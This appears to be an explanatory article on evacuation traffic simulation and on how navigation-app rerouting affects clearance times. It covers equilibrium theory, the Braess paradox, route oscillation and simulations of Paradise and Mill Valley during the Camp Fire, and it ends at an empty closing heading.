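# Simulating wildfire and hurricane evacuations when many drivers follow navigation apps

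## How evacuation traffic is simulated and what a navigation app does

An evacuation moves people out of a threatened area before a hazard such as a wildfire or hurricane arrives. In the United States, most evacuees leave by private car. *Systematic Review and Research Gaps on Wildfire Evacuations* (Zehra and Wong, 2023) reports shares of 87 to 96 percent in hurricanes and at least 94 percent in three California wildfires. Some of these drivers follow a navigation app, such as Google Maps or Waze, which computes a route from current traffic and updates it as traffic changes.

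When many evacuees get their routes from the same few navigation apps, the area may empty faster or more slowly. An app can redirect cars from a jammed exit to one with more room, but it can also send hundreds of cars down the same side street or toward a road that fire has closed. Real evacuations rarely leave records of individual vehicles, and researchers can't repeat the same fire with and without apps. They therefore rely heavily on agent-based simulations, which model each vehicle or household separately and produce congestion from the way they interact.

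### From road map to results

Chen, Shafi and Chen (2020), in *Simulation Pipeline for Traffic Evacuation in Urban Areas*, describe the whole procedure for two California towns. They began with a road map from OpenStreetMap, a free public map, and converted it into a network of links (stretches of road) and nodes (intersections). Even a small error in the network, such as a wrong lane connection at a freeway ramp or a stop sign on the wrong street, can create a traffic jam that wouldn't occur on the real road. So they checked the main roads by eye and then ran trial traffic through the network to look for false blockages.

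The next input is the number of vehicles. Chen and colleagues assumed two cars per household and spread them evenly along residential streets, with more in parking areas. Surveys support a figure well above one: in the three California fires that Zehra and Wong cite, between 49 and 62 percent of evacuees took two or more vehicles. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which requires an evacuation study for the area around every nuclear power plant, reports in its *Criteria for Development of Evacuation Time Estimate Studies* (2021) that evacuation time grows roughly in proportion to the number of vehicles, so an error in the vehicle count causes a roughly proportional error in the estimated time.

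The NRC also wants evacuation studies to count two groups that wildfire models often omit. The first is background traffic, which the NRC defines as the vehicles already on the road when the first notice goes out. Most of those inside the planning zone belong to residents who will evacuate later. Other evacuation studies use the term for vehicles that are not part of the evacuation. The second group is the "shadow evacuation" of people outside the ordered zone who leave anyway, which the NRC sets at 20 percent of residents in a surrounding belt, except around some small sites. Chen and colleagues did not model background traffic explicitly. This is a limitation in a study of navigation apps, because drivers in background traffic use the same apps and may receive the same detours.

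The modeler then decides when each car leaves. Few households go in the first minutes, most go in the middle, and some go late, so the running total of departures traces an S. A common formula for the share of vehicles that have left by time *t* is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(t − b)))

where *b* is the moment at which half have left and *a* sets how steep the curve is. A steep curve puts cars on the road faster than the exits can take them. Beyki, Santiago and colleagues (2023), in *Evacuation Simulation under Threat of Wildfire*, list several other shapes in use, from a uniform trickle to everyone leaving at once, and note that modelers often pick the two parameters by personal judgment because departure data from wildfires are so scarce. Chen and colleagues dealt with this by running a range of cases. They drew departure times from a gamma distribution, which also gives an S-shaped total, and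 varied its standard deviation from 0.2 to 1.5 hours.

Departure times also limit how much routing advice can help. When fewer than 50,000 people evacuate, the NRC finds that the time households need before leaving is a key part of the total evacuation time. If the last household leaves late and the roads are clear, a better route saves it little time.

Modelers treat destinations in different ways. Chen and colleagues regarded every exit from town as equally safe and grouped the exits into one destination, so a driver with traffic information could switch exits. Zhao and Wong (2021), in *Developing Transportation Response Strategies for Wildfire Evacuations*, randomly assigned each car a fixed destination, usually one to four miles away, in line with surveys of earlier fires. In their model, a rerouted car may take a different way out but keeps the same destination.

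Navigation apps affect the route-choice step of the simulation. The simplest rule assigns each driver the shortest path and never changes it. The alternative is rerouting, where drivers change route during the trip in response to reported traffic. The rerouting share is the percentage of evacuating vehicles that do so. Neither rule describes people especially well. According to Beyki and colleagues, evacuees tend to choose roads they already know over the shortest or fastest ones.

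The program then moves the cars, usually in one-second steps, and records their positions. Chen and colleagues averaged the recorded speeds on each road every half hour and mapped them, which showed where traffic slowed first. Such a map shows the bottlenecks, which are points, often intersections or merges, whose capacity limits the flow of the whole route.

### Three ways of moving the cars

Car-following models are the most detailed. Chen and colleagues used SUMO (Simulation of Urban Mobility), a free program in which each car drives as fast as it can without risking a collision with the car ahead. Cars also change lanes and yield at intersections, and traffic jams result from these interactions. The driving rule excludes rear-end crashes by design, which is optimistic for a road full of smoke. To break gridlock, SUMO removes a car that has waited more than 300 seconds at the front of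 an intersection and puts it back farther along its route. This can't happen on a real road, so a simulation that does it often will probably clear the area too quickly. The NRC warns that these models need a great deal of field data on driver behavior before their results become realistic.

A queue model leaves out most of that detail. In Zhao and Wong's version, a car entering a link must spend at least as long there as it would on an empty road, then joins a line at the far end. Each lane can release 1,900 cars an hour, which the program converts to a 0.53 chance per second that the next car gets through. Each car in line occupies 26 feet. Once the line reaches back to the start of the link, no more cars can enter, and the queue begins to block the roads that feed it. This effect, called spillback, can trap drivers who were heading for a different exit that is clear. The model has no lane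 changing, and it simulates nothing inside an intersection except a rule against crossing paths. Zhao and Wong also left out traffic signals, breakdowns and emergency vehicles.

Dynamic traffic assignment distributes trips over routes as conditions change during the evacuation, using a movement model to calculate how long each route takes. In its classic form, the computer simulates the evacuation, shifts some drivers to faster routes based on the resulting travel times, and repeats the process until it approaches a user equilibrium, in which no driver can shorten their trip by changing route while everyone else keeps theirs. Commuters may come close to this after months of practice, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that evacuees have little chance to learn the traffic conditions of a rare event. Pel, Bliemer and Hoogendoorn (2011), in *Modelling Traveller Behaviour under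 Emergency Evacuation Conditions*, proposed running the simulation only once for evacuations, with drivers responding to information and instructions as they go. Simulations of app use mostly take this approach.

A model can also leave out drivers' choices altogether. Borgwardt, Crawford and colleagues (2024) do this in *Evacuation Planning on Time-Expanded Networks with Integrated Wildfire Information*. They copy every intersection once for each minute of the evacuation and compute the largest flow that can reach safety in the time available. The result is a useful target for planners, but it assumes everyone follows the plan, so it doesn't predict what drivers with phones would do.

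### How an app picks a route, and how models imitate it

In its simplest form, a navigation service treats the road map as a network and gives each link a weight equal to the time it currently takes to drive. A mile of road has a weight of two minutes at 30 miles an hour and twelve minutes at 5 miles an hour. The service then searches for the path with the smallest total weight. The textbook method, Dijkstra's algorithm, starts from the car's position and repeatedly selects the unprocessed intersection that can be reached in the least time, until it reaches the destination. As new speeds come in, the service updates the weights and searches again. If traffic on that mile slowed from 30 to 5 miles an hour, the service would switch a driver to an alternative that took eight minutes.

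Simulations copy this loop, with settings that the modeler must choose. SUMO's *Automatic Routing*, a page of the program's documentation, lists them. One setting gives the probability that a vehicle carries a routing device, which amounts to the rerouting share. Another fixes how often those vehicles look for a new route. A third controls how much the past counts, either through a plain average of the latest speed readings (180 of them by default) or through the formula

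new speed = w × old speed + (1 − w) × current speed

with *w* between 0 and 1. A large *w* steadies the routes but keeps sending cars to a road for some time after it has jammed. A small one reacts quickly and may swing drivers back and forth between two roads. By default, a car changes route for any saving at all, however slight, though the modeler can demand a minimum gain. The modeler can also distort the travel times at random, so that cars with several nearly equal options spread out among them.

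The studies differ widely in how recent their drivers' traffic information is. Zhao and Wong recomputed routes every 10 seconds from the speeds of the previous 20 seconds, and likened the result to Google Maps, Apple Maps and Waze. Chen and colleagues measured speeds over periods of several minutes and averaged the last five periods, so their drivers acted on much older information. Both studies modeled drivers with live traffic data, but a road that jammed a minute ago would appear much slower to Zhao and Wong's drivers than to Chen and colleagues'.

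Neither team had a commercial routing algorithm to work with. The Chen paper is by two researchers at Google Research and a third who did the work there, but its simulation uses SUMO's own routing module. A real service may forecast traffic some minutes ahead, leave out detours that save only seconds, or divide drivers among routes on purpose. It may also take a long time to register a road closure. The simulations contain no measured values for any of this. They also assume that the app has the speed on every road and that drivers using it follow its directions at once. On balance, these assumptions probably make rerouting look more effective than it would be, although a service that deliberately spread its users out could do better than the simulated one.

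### Clearance time, delay and exposure

Clearance time is the time from the evacuation order, or another stated start, until the last vehicle has left the danger area. An evacuation time estimate (ETE) is a forecast of clearance time, or of the time by which a stated share of vehicles is safe. Studies use different start and end points, so their times are hard to compare. The NRC measures from the first instruction to the public until the last vehicle leaves the planning zone, while Zhao and Wong count a car as safe only when it is a mile beyond the evacuation zone. Because roughly the last tenth of evacuees take much longer than the rest, the NRC asks for both a 90 percent and a 100 percent figure and advises officials to base their decisions on the 90 percent figure.

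Average delay is the extra time per trip that congestion causes, compared with the same trip on empty roads. Chen and colleagues report a related measure, average trip time. They plot the percentage of cars that have departed and the percentage that have got out over time, and the area between the two curves is the average trip time. This holds even when cars overtake one another, because the sum of all exit times minus the sum of all departure times doesn't depend on the order in which cars get out.

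Neither measure takes the fire into account. Zhao and Wong also report the largest number of exposed vehicles at any one moment, meaning vehicles inside the area the fire has reached, which are at risk but not necessarily lost. In *WiSE 2.0*, a planning platform from the University of California, Los Angeles, Chalgham, Lim and colleagues (2026) compare each car's progress with the fire's arrival on every road segment along its route, and count a margin of under five minutes as a close call. Their clearance time covers only the vehicles that escaped, so it could fall in a scenario where the slowest cars no longer make it out. It therefore needs to be read together with the probability of safe evacuation, which they publish next to it.

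An evacuation plan can improve some measures while worsening another, as an invented example shows. Two neighborhoods of 600 cars each share one exit that passes 20 cars a minute, and fire will reach the nearer neighborhood after 45 minutes. If everyone leaves at the same time and the two streams alternate at the exit, the last car gets out at minute 60. At minute 45, 300 cars are still waiting, 150 of them in the neighborhood that is now on fire. Suppose officials instead hold the farther neighborhood back until minute 40. The nearer one is empty by minute 30, the exit goes unused for ten minutes, and the last car gets out at minute 70. Clearance time is ten minutes longer, but the number of exposed vehicles falls from 150 to zero. The average wait on the road also falls, from 30 minutes to 15, because the second group waited at home.

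Phased evacuation releases zones at different times, usually those nearest the danger first. Zhao and Wong's simulation produced the same trade-off on a larger scale, with peak exposure falling by 94 percent and the ETE rising by 10 percent when zones were released 30 minutes apart. Contraflow, the other traffic measure that recurs in this literature, reverses inbound lanes so that they carry traffic out. It adds capacity, but if the reversed lanes end too soon, the queue forms where they stop.

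### Wildfires and hurricanes

People typically have hours of warning before a wildfire evacuation, but sometimes they have minutes or none. With a hurricane they usually get at least a day. Zhao and Wong point out that people escaping a fire mostly stay within the region, whereas a hurricane evacuation can cover more than 100 miles and end in another state. Fires threaten smaller areas and fewer people, but many of the communities at risk have very few ways out, and Beyki and colleagues note that some have a single road.

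On a long highway trip away from a hurricane, a navigation app has hours to collect good traffic data and many junctions where a new route might save time. In a wildfire, drivers leaving a hill town may need help choosing among three or four roads out, and they may have to choose before the first queue appears in the traffic data. If there is only one road out, the app cannot reroute them.

The size of the area also affects the choice of model. For hurricanes, planners often use macroscopic models, which treat the traffic on each road as a stream with an average speed. These models can cover several states, but they do not track individual drivers, such as one who leaves the highway on a navigation app's advice. Beyki and colleagues consider them unsuitable for finding the causes of congestion on a particular road.

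## Theory of route choice when many drivers follow the same kind of advice

Suppose a town has 3,000 vehicles and two exits, A and B. Each exit can pass 1,000 vehicles an hour, the drive to either takes equally long, and everyone sets off at once. If all the drivers use exit A, the town takes three hours to empty. If 15 percent of them (450 vehicles) use B instead, A has 2,550 vehicles to pass and the clearance time drops to 2.55 hours. An even split reduces it to 1.5 hours. No routing advice can do better, because the two exits together can pass only 2,000 vehicles an hour.

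If B is a small road that carries only 200 cars an hour, the gains disappear when far fewer drivers are sent there. The best plan then sends one car in six to B and clears the town in 2.5 hours. If an app sent 30 percent of drivers there, the last of those 900 cars would get out after 4.5 hours, an hour and a half later than if nobody had used B.

In the example with two equal exits, if all 3,000 drivers act on the same outdated report that B is empty, clearance time returns to three hours, because the whole queue has moved from A to B. If the drivers instead split evenly and B closes after 30 minutes, only 1,000 cars have left by then. The other 2,000 must all use A, which adds two hours, so clearance takes 2.5 hours even if turning around takes no time. Advance warning of the closure would spare the 1,000 cars still in line at B from turning back, but it wouldn't shorten clearance, because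 both exits were already running at capacity while they were open.

### User equilibrium and system optimum

In the next case, the drivers reach the fork in quick succession, and each joins the line that will get them out sooner. If the driving times are equal, they alternate between the exits, and the town clears in 1.5 hours. If the drive to B takes half an hour longer than the drive to A, the first 500 drivers all choose A. By then the wait at A is also half an hour, so later drivers alternate. In total, 1,750 cars use A and 1,250 use B, and both lines are empty after 1.75 hours.

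Both outcomes are user equilibria, because no driver could have left sooner by changing route alone. Cabannes (2022), in *The impact of information-aware routing on road traffic*, a doctoral thesis from the University of California, Berkeley, gives the formal condition. Let h_p be the number of cars per hour on route p, and T_p the time that route takes in the resulting traffic. For every pair of origin and destination,

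if h_p > 0, then T_p = the smallest T_q among all routes q between the same two points

So all the routes in use take the same time, and no unused route is faster. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone.

The system optimum is the traffic pattern that is best for all drivers together by a stated measure. The usual measure is total travel time. If t(f) is the time needed to drive a road that carries f cars an hour, the system optimum minimizes

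the sum of f × t(f) over all roads

A planner who cared more about clearance time or exposed vehicles would minimize those instead, and might get a different pattern.

In the two-exit town, the user equilibrium is also the system optimum, for both clearance time and total travel time. Both exits run at capacity from the moment cars can reach them until the evacuation ends, so no other plan could get more cars out by any given minute. Usually the two differ, and *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025), a textbook, explains the gap by externalities, which are costs or benefits that one person's decision brings to people who had no say in it. One more car on a road adds its own travel time, t(f), to the total. It also adds f × t′(f), the delay to the cars already there, where t′ is the rate at which travel time rises with traffic. A driver looking for the fastest route considers only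 t(f).

The second amount can be large. A common formula for travel time, which Cabannes also uses, is

t(f) = t₀ × (1 + 0.15 × (f/c)⁴)

where t₀ is the time on an empty road and c is the road's capacity. Take a road that needs ten minutes when empty and is running exactly at capacity. An additional driver spends 11.5 minutes on it and costs the other drivers six minutes between them. Spillback is a harsher version of this effect, because no one waiting for exit B has a reason to consider the drivers that the line blocks on their way to exit A.

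### The Braess paradox

In 1968 Dietrich Braess showed that a new road can make every driver's trip longer. In the standard example, 4,000 drivers can choose between two routes. One begins with a narrow road that takes n/100 minutes when n drivers use it, then follows a highway that always takes 45 minutes. The other begins with a 45-minute highway and ends with a narrow road of the same kind. The drivers split evenly, so each trip takes 2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes.

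Then a shortcut opens between the midpoints of the two routes, and crossing it takes no time. A narrow road takes at most 40 minutes, even with all 4,000 drivers on it, so it is always faster than a highway. Everyone now takes the first narrow road, crosses over and takes the second, and the trip lasts 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. A driver who went back to one of the old routes alone would need 85 minutes, so no one gains by avoiding the shortcut, even though all 4,000 would save 15 minutes if it closed. In the system optimum, only 500 drivers use the shortcut, and the average trip takes about 64.7 minutes.

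Whether the shortcut helps also depends on the amount of traffic. On these same roads, it speeds up everyone's trip when there are fewer than 3,000 drivers, slows everyone down when there are between 3,000 and 9,000, and goes unused above 9,000. Traffic in an evacuation builds up and then drains away, so a connecting street that helps the first drivers could slow traffic an hour later.

For trips between one origin and one destination, the paradox requires a link that joins two routes partway along. It can't occur in a network made only by placing roads end to end or side by side. The two-exit town is such a network if both exits count as the same destination, so opening exit B can't lengthen the trip in user equilibrium. The paradox also can't occur on a strict tree of roads, because each house has only one way out. Chen and colleagues describe the networks of Paradise and Mill Valley as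 tree-like, which leaves few places where the paradox could occur. A street grid between two parallel highways has the necessary links, but it produces the paradox only for certain ranges of travel times and traffic volumes. With many origins and destinations, the paradox isn't ruled out even when roads are only placed end to end or side by side.

An app can have the same effect as a new road if it shows drivers a shortcut they didn't know about. In one of two cases that Cabannes worked out on a Braess network with 100 vehicles, drivers without the app don't know the shortcut and split evenly between the outer routes. By Cabannes's formulas, everyone's trip then takes 3.5 time units, while the first driver with the app needs only 3.25. As more drivers get the app, trips become longer for drivers with and without it. Once a quarter of drivers have it, its users' trips take 3.5 units, as everyone's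 did at the start, and from one half onward all trips take 3.75.

In the other case, drivers without the app know only the route over the shortcut. They crowd onto it, and the trip takes 4.25 units of time. App users spread out over the other two routes, and travel times fall for everyone, again to 3.75. Both cases end in the same user equilibrium, but the drivers started from a better pattern in the first case and a worse one in the second. The benefit of an app in an evacuation therefore depends on where people would have driven without it. An app can help a lot if they would all have taken the main road out of habit.

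### What happens as more drivers use apps

In *Negative externalities of GPS-enabled routing applications*, Thai, Laurent-Brouty and Bayen (2016) studied how everyday traffic changes as the share of app users grows. They divided Los Angeles drivers into two classes. "Routed" drivers take the fastest route, while the others know little about minor roads and prefer major ones. In equilibrium, all the routes a class uses are equally good by that class's own standard. The Berkeley team recomputed this equilibrium as it raised the share of routed drivers.

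*Negative Externalities of GPS-Enabled Applications* (Thai, Laurent and Bayen, 2017), the slides for a later talk, illustrates the computation with ten units of traffic and three routes. The program first puts all ten units on the route that is fastest when empty. That route is now the slowest, so the program moves some units to the next route, and continues until the routes in use take equally long. The early steps delay no one in a computer, but if evacuees went through them on the road, each step would leave a real queue.

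More routed drivers meant shorter average travel times and fewer total miles in Los Angeles, but more traffic on minor roads. Boing Boing's *GPS routing increases city throughput by shifting traffic jams onto residential streets* (2018) quotes the team's finding that the share of drivers who spend 10 to 20 minutes on low-capacity roads rises sharply as routing spreads. Each additional 10 percent of routed drivers also increased traffic on these roads by a large percentage, partly because the roads carried so little traffic before. But people who live on a residential street in an evacuation zone also need it to get out, and even a modest number of extra cars could delay them.

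The group later presented its work at the 2018 meeting of the Transportation Research Board, according to Route Fifty (2018), and Cabannes and colleagues published a paper on GPS routing through the board that year. Cabannes's thesis describes the same work at length. In its model, app users know every route, while other drivers follow the direction signs, which limits their choice of routes. Cabannes measures how far traffic is from a user equilibrium by the time that an average driver could save by switching alone to the best route. App users are already on the best route, so this average equals the share of drivers without the app multiplied by the time the app would save them. Cabannes proves that, if every road slows down as traffic increases, this average never rises as the share of app users grows, and reaches zero when everyone has the app. The proof does not cover total delay, which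 can rise or fall, as in the two Braess cases.

In a small example, 20,000 cars an hour travel on a highway with a capacity of 6,000 cars an hour and two arterial roads with a capacity of 2,000 each. Drivers without the app stay on the highway. The first app users take one arterial until it is as slow as the other, and later users split between the two. When 18 percent of drivers use the app, all three roads take equally long, and more app use has no further effect.

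Eighteen percent may not be enough in an evacuation. At that point the highway in the example carries 16,400 cars an hour, nearly three times its capacity. The travel-time formula allows this, but a real highway would pass only about 6,000 cars an hour, and the rest would wait in a growing line. In the two-exit town, where the exits have a hard limit, clearance time reaches its minimum only when half the drivers go to B.

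Cabannes also ran the model on a Los Angeles network with 96,077 origin-destination pairs, raising the app share one percentage point at a time. For trips from near Compton to just north of Burbank, almost all app users took a detour through Pasadena while the app share was below 35 percent. Above that level, app users stopped taking the detour because drivers on other trips had filled it and it was no longer faster. A detour that saves time for a few early users may stop doing so once the app is popular, even if no one else is making the same trip. In an evacuation, background traffic could fill a good detour in the same way.

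Traffic data from the Los Angeles area fit this account. Peak-hour traffic on one off-ramp of Interstate 210 in Arcadia tripled between 2014 and 2017. Trips on streets parallel to the freeway took about 20 percent longer in the first half of 2015 than a year earlier, while freeway travel times barely changed. Cabannes thinks apps are the likely cause but can't confirm it, because road detectors count cars without recording where each one came from or is going.

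Schade, Savino and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic jam by GPS*, analyzed 90 news articles about traffic trouble linked to navigation technology. The complaints included congestion and safety problems in residential areas. Because the articles were selected for reporting trouble, they can show what kinds of problems occur, but not how common they are or how much time the same apps saved on other roads.

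### Swings between routes

In the equilibrium studies, drivers have accurate travel times. When many drivers act on the same outdated information, they can overload one route and then the other. Suppose the 3,000 cars in the two-exit town reach the fork at a steady 2,000 an hour for an hour and a half. The exits can handle exactly 2,000 cars an hour between them, so an even split would leave no queue. Suppose also that a share r of the drivers follow an app that recommends the exit with the shorter queue and updates its advice every D hours, while the other drivers split evenly.

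The first report favors B. Until the next update, B receives 1,000 × (1 + r) cars an hour but passes only 1,000, so a line of 1,000 × r × D cars builds up. Exit A meanwhile has spare room. The next report shows that A is clear, and all the app users switch to A. A line of the same length forms there while the one at B drains. The advice flips at every update, and when the last car arrives at the fork there is still a line to clear:

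clearance time = 1.5 hours + r × D

The added evacuation time depends on the share of drivers who reroute multiplied by the update delay. If everyone follows the app and it updates every 15 minutes, the line swings between the exits by 250 cars and the evacuation takes 15 minutes longer. With 20 percent of drivers on the app, the line swings by 50 cars and the evacuation takes three minutes longer. If everyone uses the app but it updates every minute, the delay adds one minute. When all drivers follow an app that never updates, clearance again takes three hours, as it did with the old report about B.

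The loss is larger if the information is already old when the app receives it. Suppose everyone follows the app, which updates every 15 minutes with a report of traffic 15 minutes earlier, and drivers keep to the previous advice when a report shows no difference. They all head for B for the first half hour, and the loss doubles to 30 minutes.

Some of the simulation settings described earlier can dampen these swings. Random variation in travel times, or a rule that drivers switch only for a worthwhile gain, keeps app users from all changing routes at once. This has much the same effect as a smaller r. Averaging past speeds over a long period, however, can act like a larger D.

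Cabannes similarly argues that if travel times update only every 20 minutes, drivers will keep entering a road after it has jammed. To avoid this, Cabannes used one-minute updates in a detailed simulation of the Interstate 210 corridor between Pasadena and Monrovia. Cabannes didn't test slower updates, so the thesis doesn't show how much harm they do.

As use of the simulated app rose from 10 to 90 percent, the time that drivers could save by switching routes fell overall, but it increased slightly at 30, 50, 80 and 90 percent. Cabannes attributes these increases to the app's lack of a forecast. The app sent many drivers to a road that was fast at that moment, and their arrival slowed it. In this experiment, only drivers traveling between one origin and one destination changed their behavior, while more than 75,000 vehicles entered the network each hour. In an evacuation, a large part of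 the traffic might respond to the same advice, which would probably make the error larger.

### Can evacuees reach an equilibrium?

Commuters have months to settle into a user equilibrium, but evacuees usually get one attempt. In *EVAQ*, a paper on their evacuation model, Pel, Bliemer and Hoogendoorn object that the equilibrium assumption ignores drivers' unfamiliarity with evacuation traffic. Even a driver who knows every road in town has probably never seen them all fill up in the same hour. Chen and colleagues add that the traffic rules may change, as when officials reverse the inbound lanes.

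Lindell and Prater (2007), in *Critical Behavioral Assumptions in Evacuation Time Estimate Analysis for Private Vehicles*, argue more broadly that engineers had built sophisticated models of hurricane evacuation traffic but had made poor use of what social scientists know about how people behave. This can make an evacuation time estimate (ETE) seriously wrong. For the two-exit town, an equilibrium model predicts 1.5 hours, but the evacuation takes three hours if everybody uses exit A out of habit.

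Live traffic data partly answers the objection, because a driver whose phone shows a two-hour line at exit A can avoid it without any experience of past evacuations. Chen and colleagues therefore treat repeated rerouting based on recent speeds as a rough approximation of a user equilibrium that changes over time.

The approximation is weakest at the start of an evacuation. An equilibrium depends on how long each route will take for a driver who chooses it now, including the delay from cars that haven't yet reached the bottleneck, but live data shows only how fast cars are moving. When the evacuation of the two-exit town begins, both roads are clear, and if A is slightly shorter, an app without a forecast will recommend it to everyone. By the time a line of cars shows up in the data, hundreds of drivers may be in it with no easy way to turn around. A service could forecast the line, but it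 would have to estimate how many households are about to leave and which roads will stay open, and records of ordinary rush hours are little help with either estimate.

Several modelers have therefore dropped the equilibrium assumption, as Pel and colleagues did in their one-pass model. In *Traffic Assignment Models In Road Evacuation*, De Maio, Musolino and Vitetta let some drivers repeat their everyday choice while others choose differently. Their model draws on live information, experience from ordinary days and drivers' own traffic forecasts.

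For a 2025 report, LTRC, Louisiana's transportation research center, compared 20 simulation scenarios with traffic observed during the evacuation for Hurricane Ida. The best match came from a model in which drivers look for the fastest route, with some randomness, and half of them are informed by live data. This is one storm and one set of scenarios, and a good match on traffic volumes doesn't prove that half the drivers used live data. Still, the result gives modelers a reason to test a mixture of informed and uninformed drivers before they assume that everyone has found the best route.

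## Simulations of Paradise and Mill Valley with fixed routes and with rerouting

Chen and colleagues simulated evacuations of two Northern California towns, Paradise and Mill Valley, with either every driver or no driver following live traffic data. Paradise burned in the Camp Fire of November 8, 2018, the deadliest wildfire in the state's history, so they could compare the model with a real evacuation. Mill Valley, north of San Francisco, has a high fire risk and few roads out of its narrow valley, but it hasn't had a large fire recently.

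### The evacuation of Paradise

*A Case Study of the Camp Fire* (Maranghides, Link and colleagues, 2023), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reconstructs the day from radio logs, 911 calls, photographs and discussions with first responders. The fire started at about 6:20 a.m., 7.5 miles from Paradise, and by 7:44 windblown embers were starting fires in the east of town. Two minutes later the incident commander requested the town's first evacuation orders, for the zones east of Pentz Road. At 8:03 the county's emergency dispatchers told the Paradise police that the whole town was under evacuation orders, although the commander had so far requested only a warning for the western zones. The main fire reached Pentz Road about half an hour later.

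Officials had planned to evacuate a few of Paradise's 14 zones at a time because they expected gridlock if everyone left at once. Instead, everyone had to leave at once, during the morning commute. Four roads lead south out of Paradise. Skyway, the main one, has two lanes in each direction, while Clark, Neal and Pentz Roads have one. The only other way out is north on Skyway, a long mountain route through neighboring Magalia.

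Pentz Road was jammed in places by 8:15, and the Los Angeles Times (2018) reported that the roads out of town gridlocked within an hour of the first order. Fire closed the upper part of Skyway by 9:00. Over the next hour it overran stopped traffic on Pentz Road and two cross streets, Pearson and Bille Roads, then closed Clark Road just south of town. Most of the evacuation took place between 8:00 a.m. and 2:15 p.m., and fire closed at least two of the four southern roads for 68 percent of that time. Drives that normally took 25 minutes took several hours, according to NIST's *Life Safety During the Camp Fire*, a summary of the reconstruction.

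Police officers and public works crews directed traffic at the main intersections and opened inbound lanes to outbound traffic on Clark Road, Skyway and finally Neal Road. This moved more cars out of town, but those on Clark Road backed up at a four-way stop six miles south of Paradise. By 10:50 a.m. the line there was five miles long, and its end was within half a mile of the advancing fire.

Maranghides and colleagues located 235 vehicles that drivers had abandoned in the road, more than half of them burned. A one-mile stretch of upper Skyway held 85 of these, and half a mile of eastern Pearson Road held 39. Of the 85 people who died, 19 were trying to evacuate. The other 66 were not, or investigators could not tell. Eliminating traffic jams would therefore not have saved everyone.

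### Fixed routes against rerouting

The simulation put 23,635 vehicles on the roads in Paradise and 12,212 in Mill Valley. On average, vehicles departed three hours after the start. In the main comparison, the standard deviation of departure times was 0.7 hours for Paradise and 0.5 hours for Mill Valley, so about two-thirds of the vehicles in Paradise left within an hour and 24 minutes of one another.

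In the runs with fixed routes, each driver takes the shortest path to the nearest exit road and keeps to it however long the line becomes. Chen and colleagues intended this as the bad case, in which drivers have no traffic information because, for example, the cellular network has failed. In the runs with rerouting, every car looks for the fastest way out once a minute, using recent average speeds, and can switch to another exit. A last set of runs kept the rerouting and added contraflow. The results are average trip times, from departure until the car leaves town:

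| Town | Fixed routes | Rerouting | Rerouting and contraflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paradise | 1.77 hours (106 minutes) | 0.73 hours (44 minutes) | 0.25 hours (15 minutes) |
| Mill Valley | 1.24 hours (74 minutes) | 1.05 hours (63 minutes) | 0.26 hours (16 minutes) |

The paper lists these figures in the opposite order from its scenarios, so a reader could think the fixed routes gave the shortest trips. Its other results show the correct order. In Paradise, the time between half the cars departing and half getting out was about 1.5 hours with fixed routes, one hour with rerouting, and 0.36 hours with both rerouting and contraflow.

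Rerouting thus cut the average trip by 59 percent in Paradise but by only 15 percent in Mill Valley. When departures in Paradise were spread out so widely that the roads stayed clear, the average trip took 13 minutes, so congestion added about an hour and a half to the average trip there with fixed routes and half an hour with rerouting.

### Four exits to balance, or two

Both towns have tree-like road networks, so a driver in the model has few ways to reach a given exit and mainly chooses which exit to use. With fixed routes, that choice depends only on distance, and some exits get far more cars than they can handle.

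Maps of the simulated speeds in Paradise show this. The first jam formed before the peak of departures, at a stop sign where Pentz Road meets Pearson Road. It spread into the residential streets around the main intersections and hardly eased for an hour after the peak. Two hours after the peak, all of Pentz Road and parts of central Skyway were still blocked, but Clark Road and the upper part of Skyway had cleared. Rerouting sends some of the drivers waiting for one exit to another that has room, much as the drivers in the two-exit town gained by splitting between A and B.

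Something similar happened on the day of the fire. At 9:15 a.m., with Skyway backed up through the town, police reported that traffic on Neal Road was light and that it could take some cars from Skyway. A navigation app would probably have found this spare capacity too. But officials were also considering whether to keep Neal Road open for incoming fire engines, and they didn't turn both lanes outbound until 9:45. If an app had filled the road earlier, it would have helped some evacuees but might have delayed the engines. By 11:15, cars stood bumper to bumper on Neal Road from the edge of town down to Highway 99, so the spare capacity lasted two hours at most.

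Mill Valley has fewer roads to spread traffic across. Nearly everyone in the north and center leaves by East Blithedale Avenue, and people in the south have only Shoreline Highway, with one lane in each direction. In the simulation with fixed routes, four traffic lights on the last 0.7 miles of East Blithedale slowed the whole avenue and backed traffic up into downtown. Shoreline Highway also jammed, so even a driver with perfect information about both roads would have had little reason to switch.

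### Why the intersections still set the pace

Rerouting can send cars to different intersections without increasing the number of cars each intersection can handle. Traffic lights timed for ordinary days give green time to side streets and to inbound traffic, which hardly exists in an evacuation. Stop signs slow the flow because every car has to stop. Where a residential street joins a full main road, cars wait for a gap that may not come, and the line backs up into the neighborhood.

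In normal use, the four southern roads have five outbound lanes between them. At 1,900 cars per lane per hour, the rate Zhao and Wong use, they could carry 9,500 cars an hour. Departures in the Paradise simulation peak at nearly 14,000 an hour, so some waiting is unavoidable. But by a rough calculation, if drivers split perfectly among the exits and every lane carried 1,900 cars an hour, the average car would wait less than ten minutes, compared with roughly half an hour in the rerouting run. Most of the difference probably comes from signals, stop signs and merges, and the rest from drivers reacting to jams after they have formed.

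In their contraflow plan for Paradise, Chen and colleagues reversed the inbound lanes of Skyway, Clark Road and Pentz Road and left Neal Road's inbound lane to emergency vehicles. At the main intersections, they removed the movements that conflict with outbound traffic so it no longer had to stop. At some intersections, they also closed one lane of the main road to give cars from the cross streets their own lane to turn into.

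In Mill Valley, the researchers divided East Blithedale into three separate paths. Two led to Highway 101 northbound by different ramps, and the third led to Highway 101 southbound through a local street. They removed the traffic lights and banned lane changes along part of the avenue. They left Shoreline Highway unchanged because its inbound lane was the only way in for rescuers, and the highway jammed in this run too.

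With nine outbound lanes instead of five, the exits of Paradise could carry about 17,000 cars an hour by the same rough calculation. That is more than the peak departure rate, and the main roads stayed clear in the simulation.

The study did not simulate contraflow with fixed routes, so it can't show how much of the improvement would remain if drivers had no live information, or whether rerouting still matters once the main roads flow freely. In Mill Valley, rerouting alone saved 11 minutes and adding contraflow saved another 47, so most of the improvement evidently came from the changes to the road. In Paradise, how much of the improvement is attributed to each measure could depend on which is added first.

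### Sudden departures, fewer cars and a closed exit

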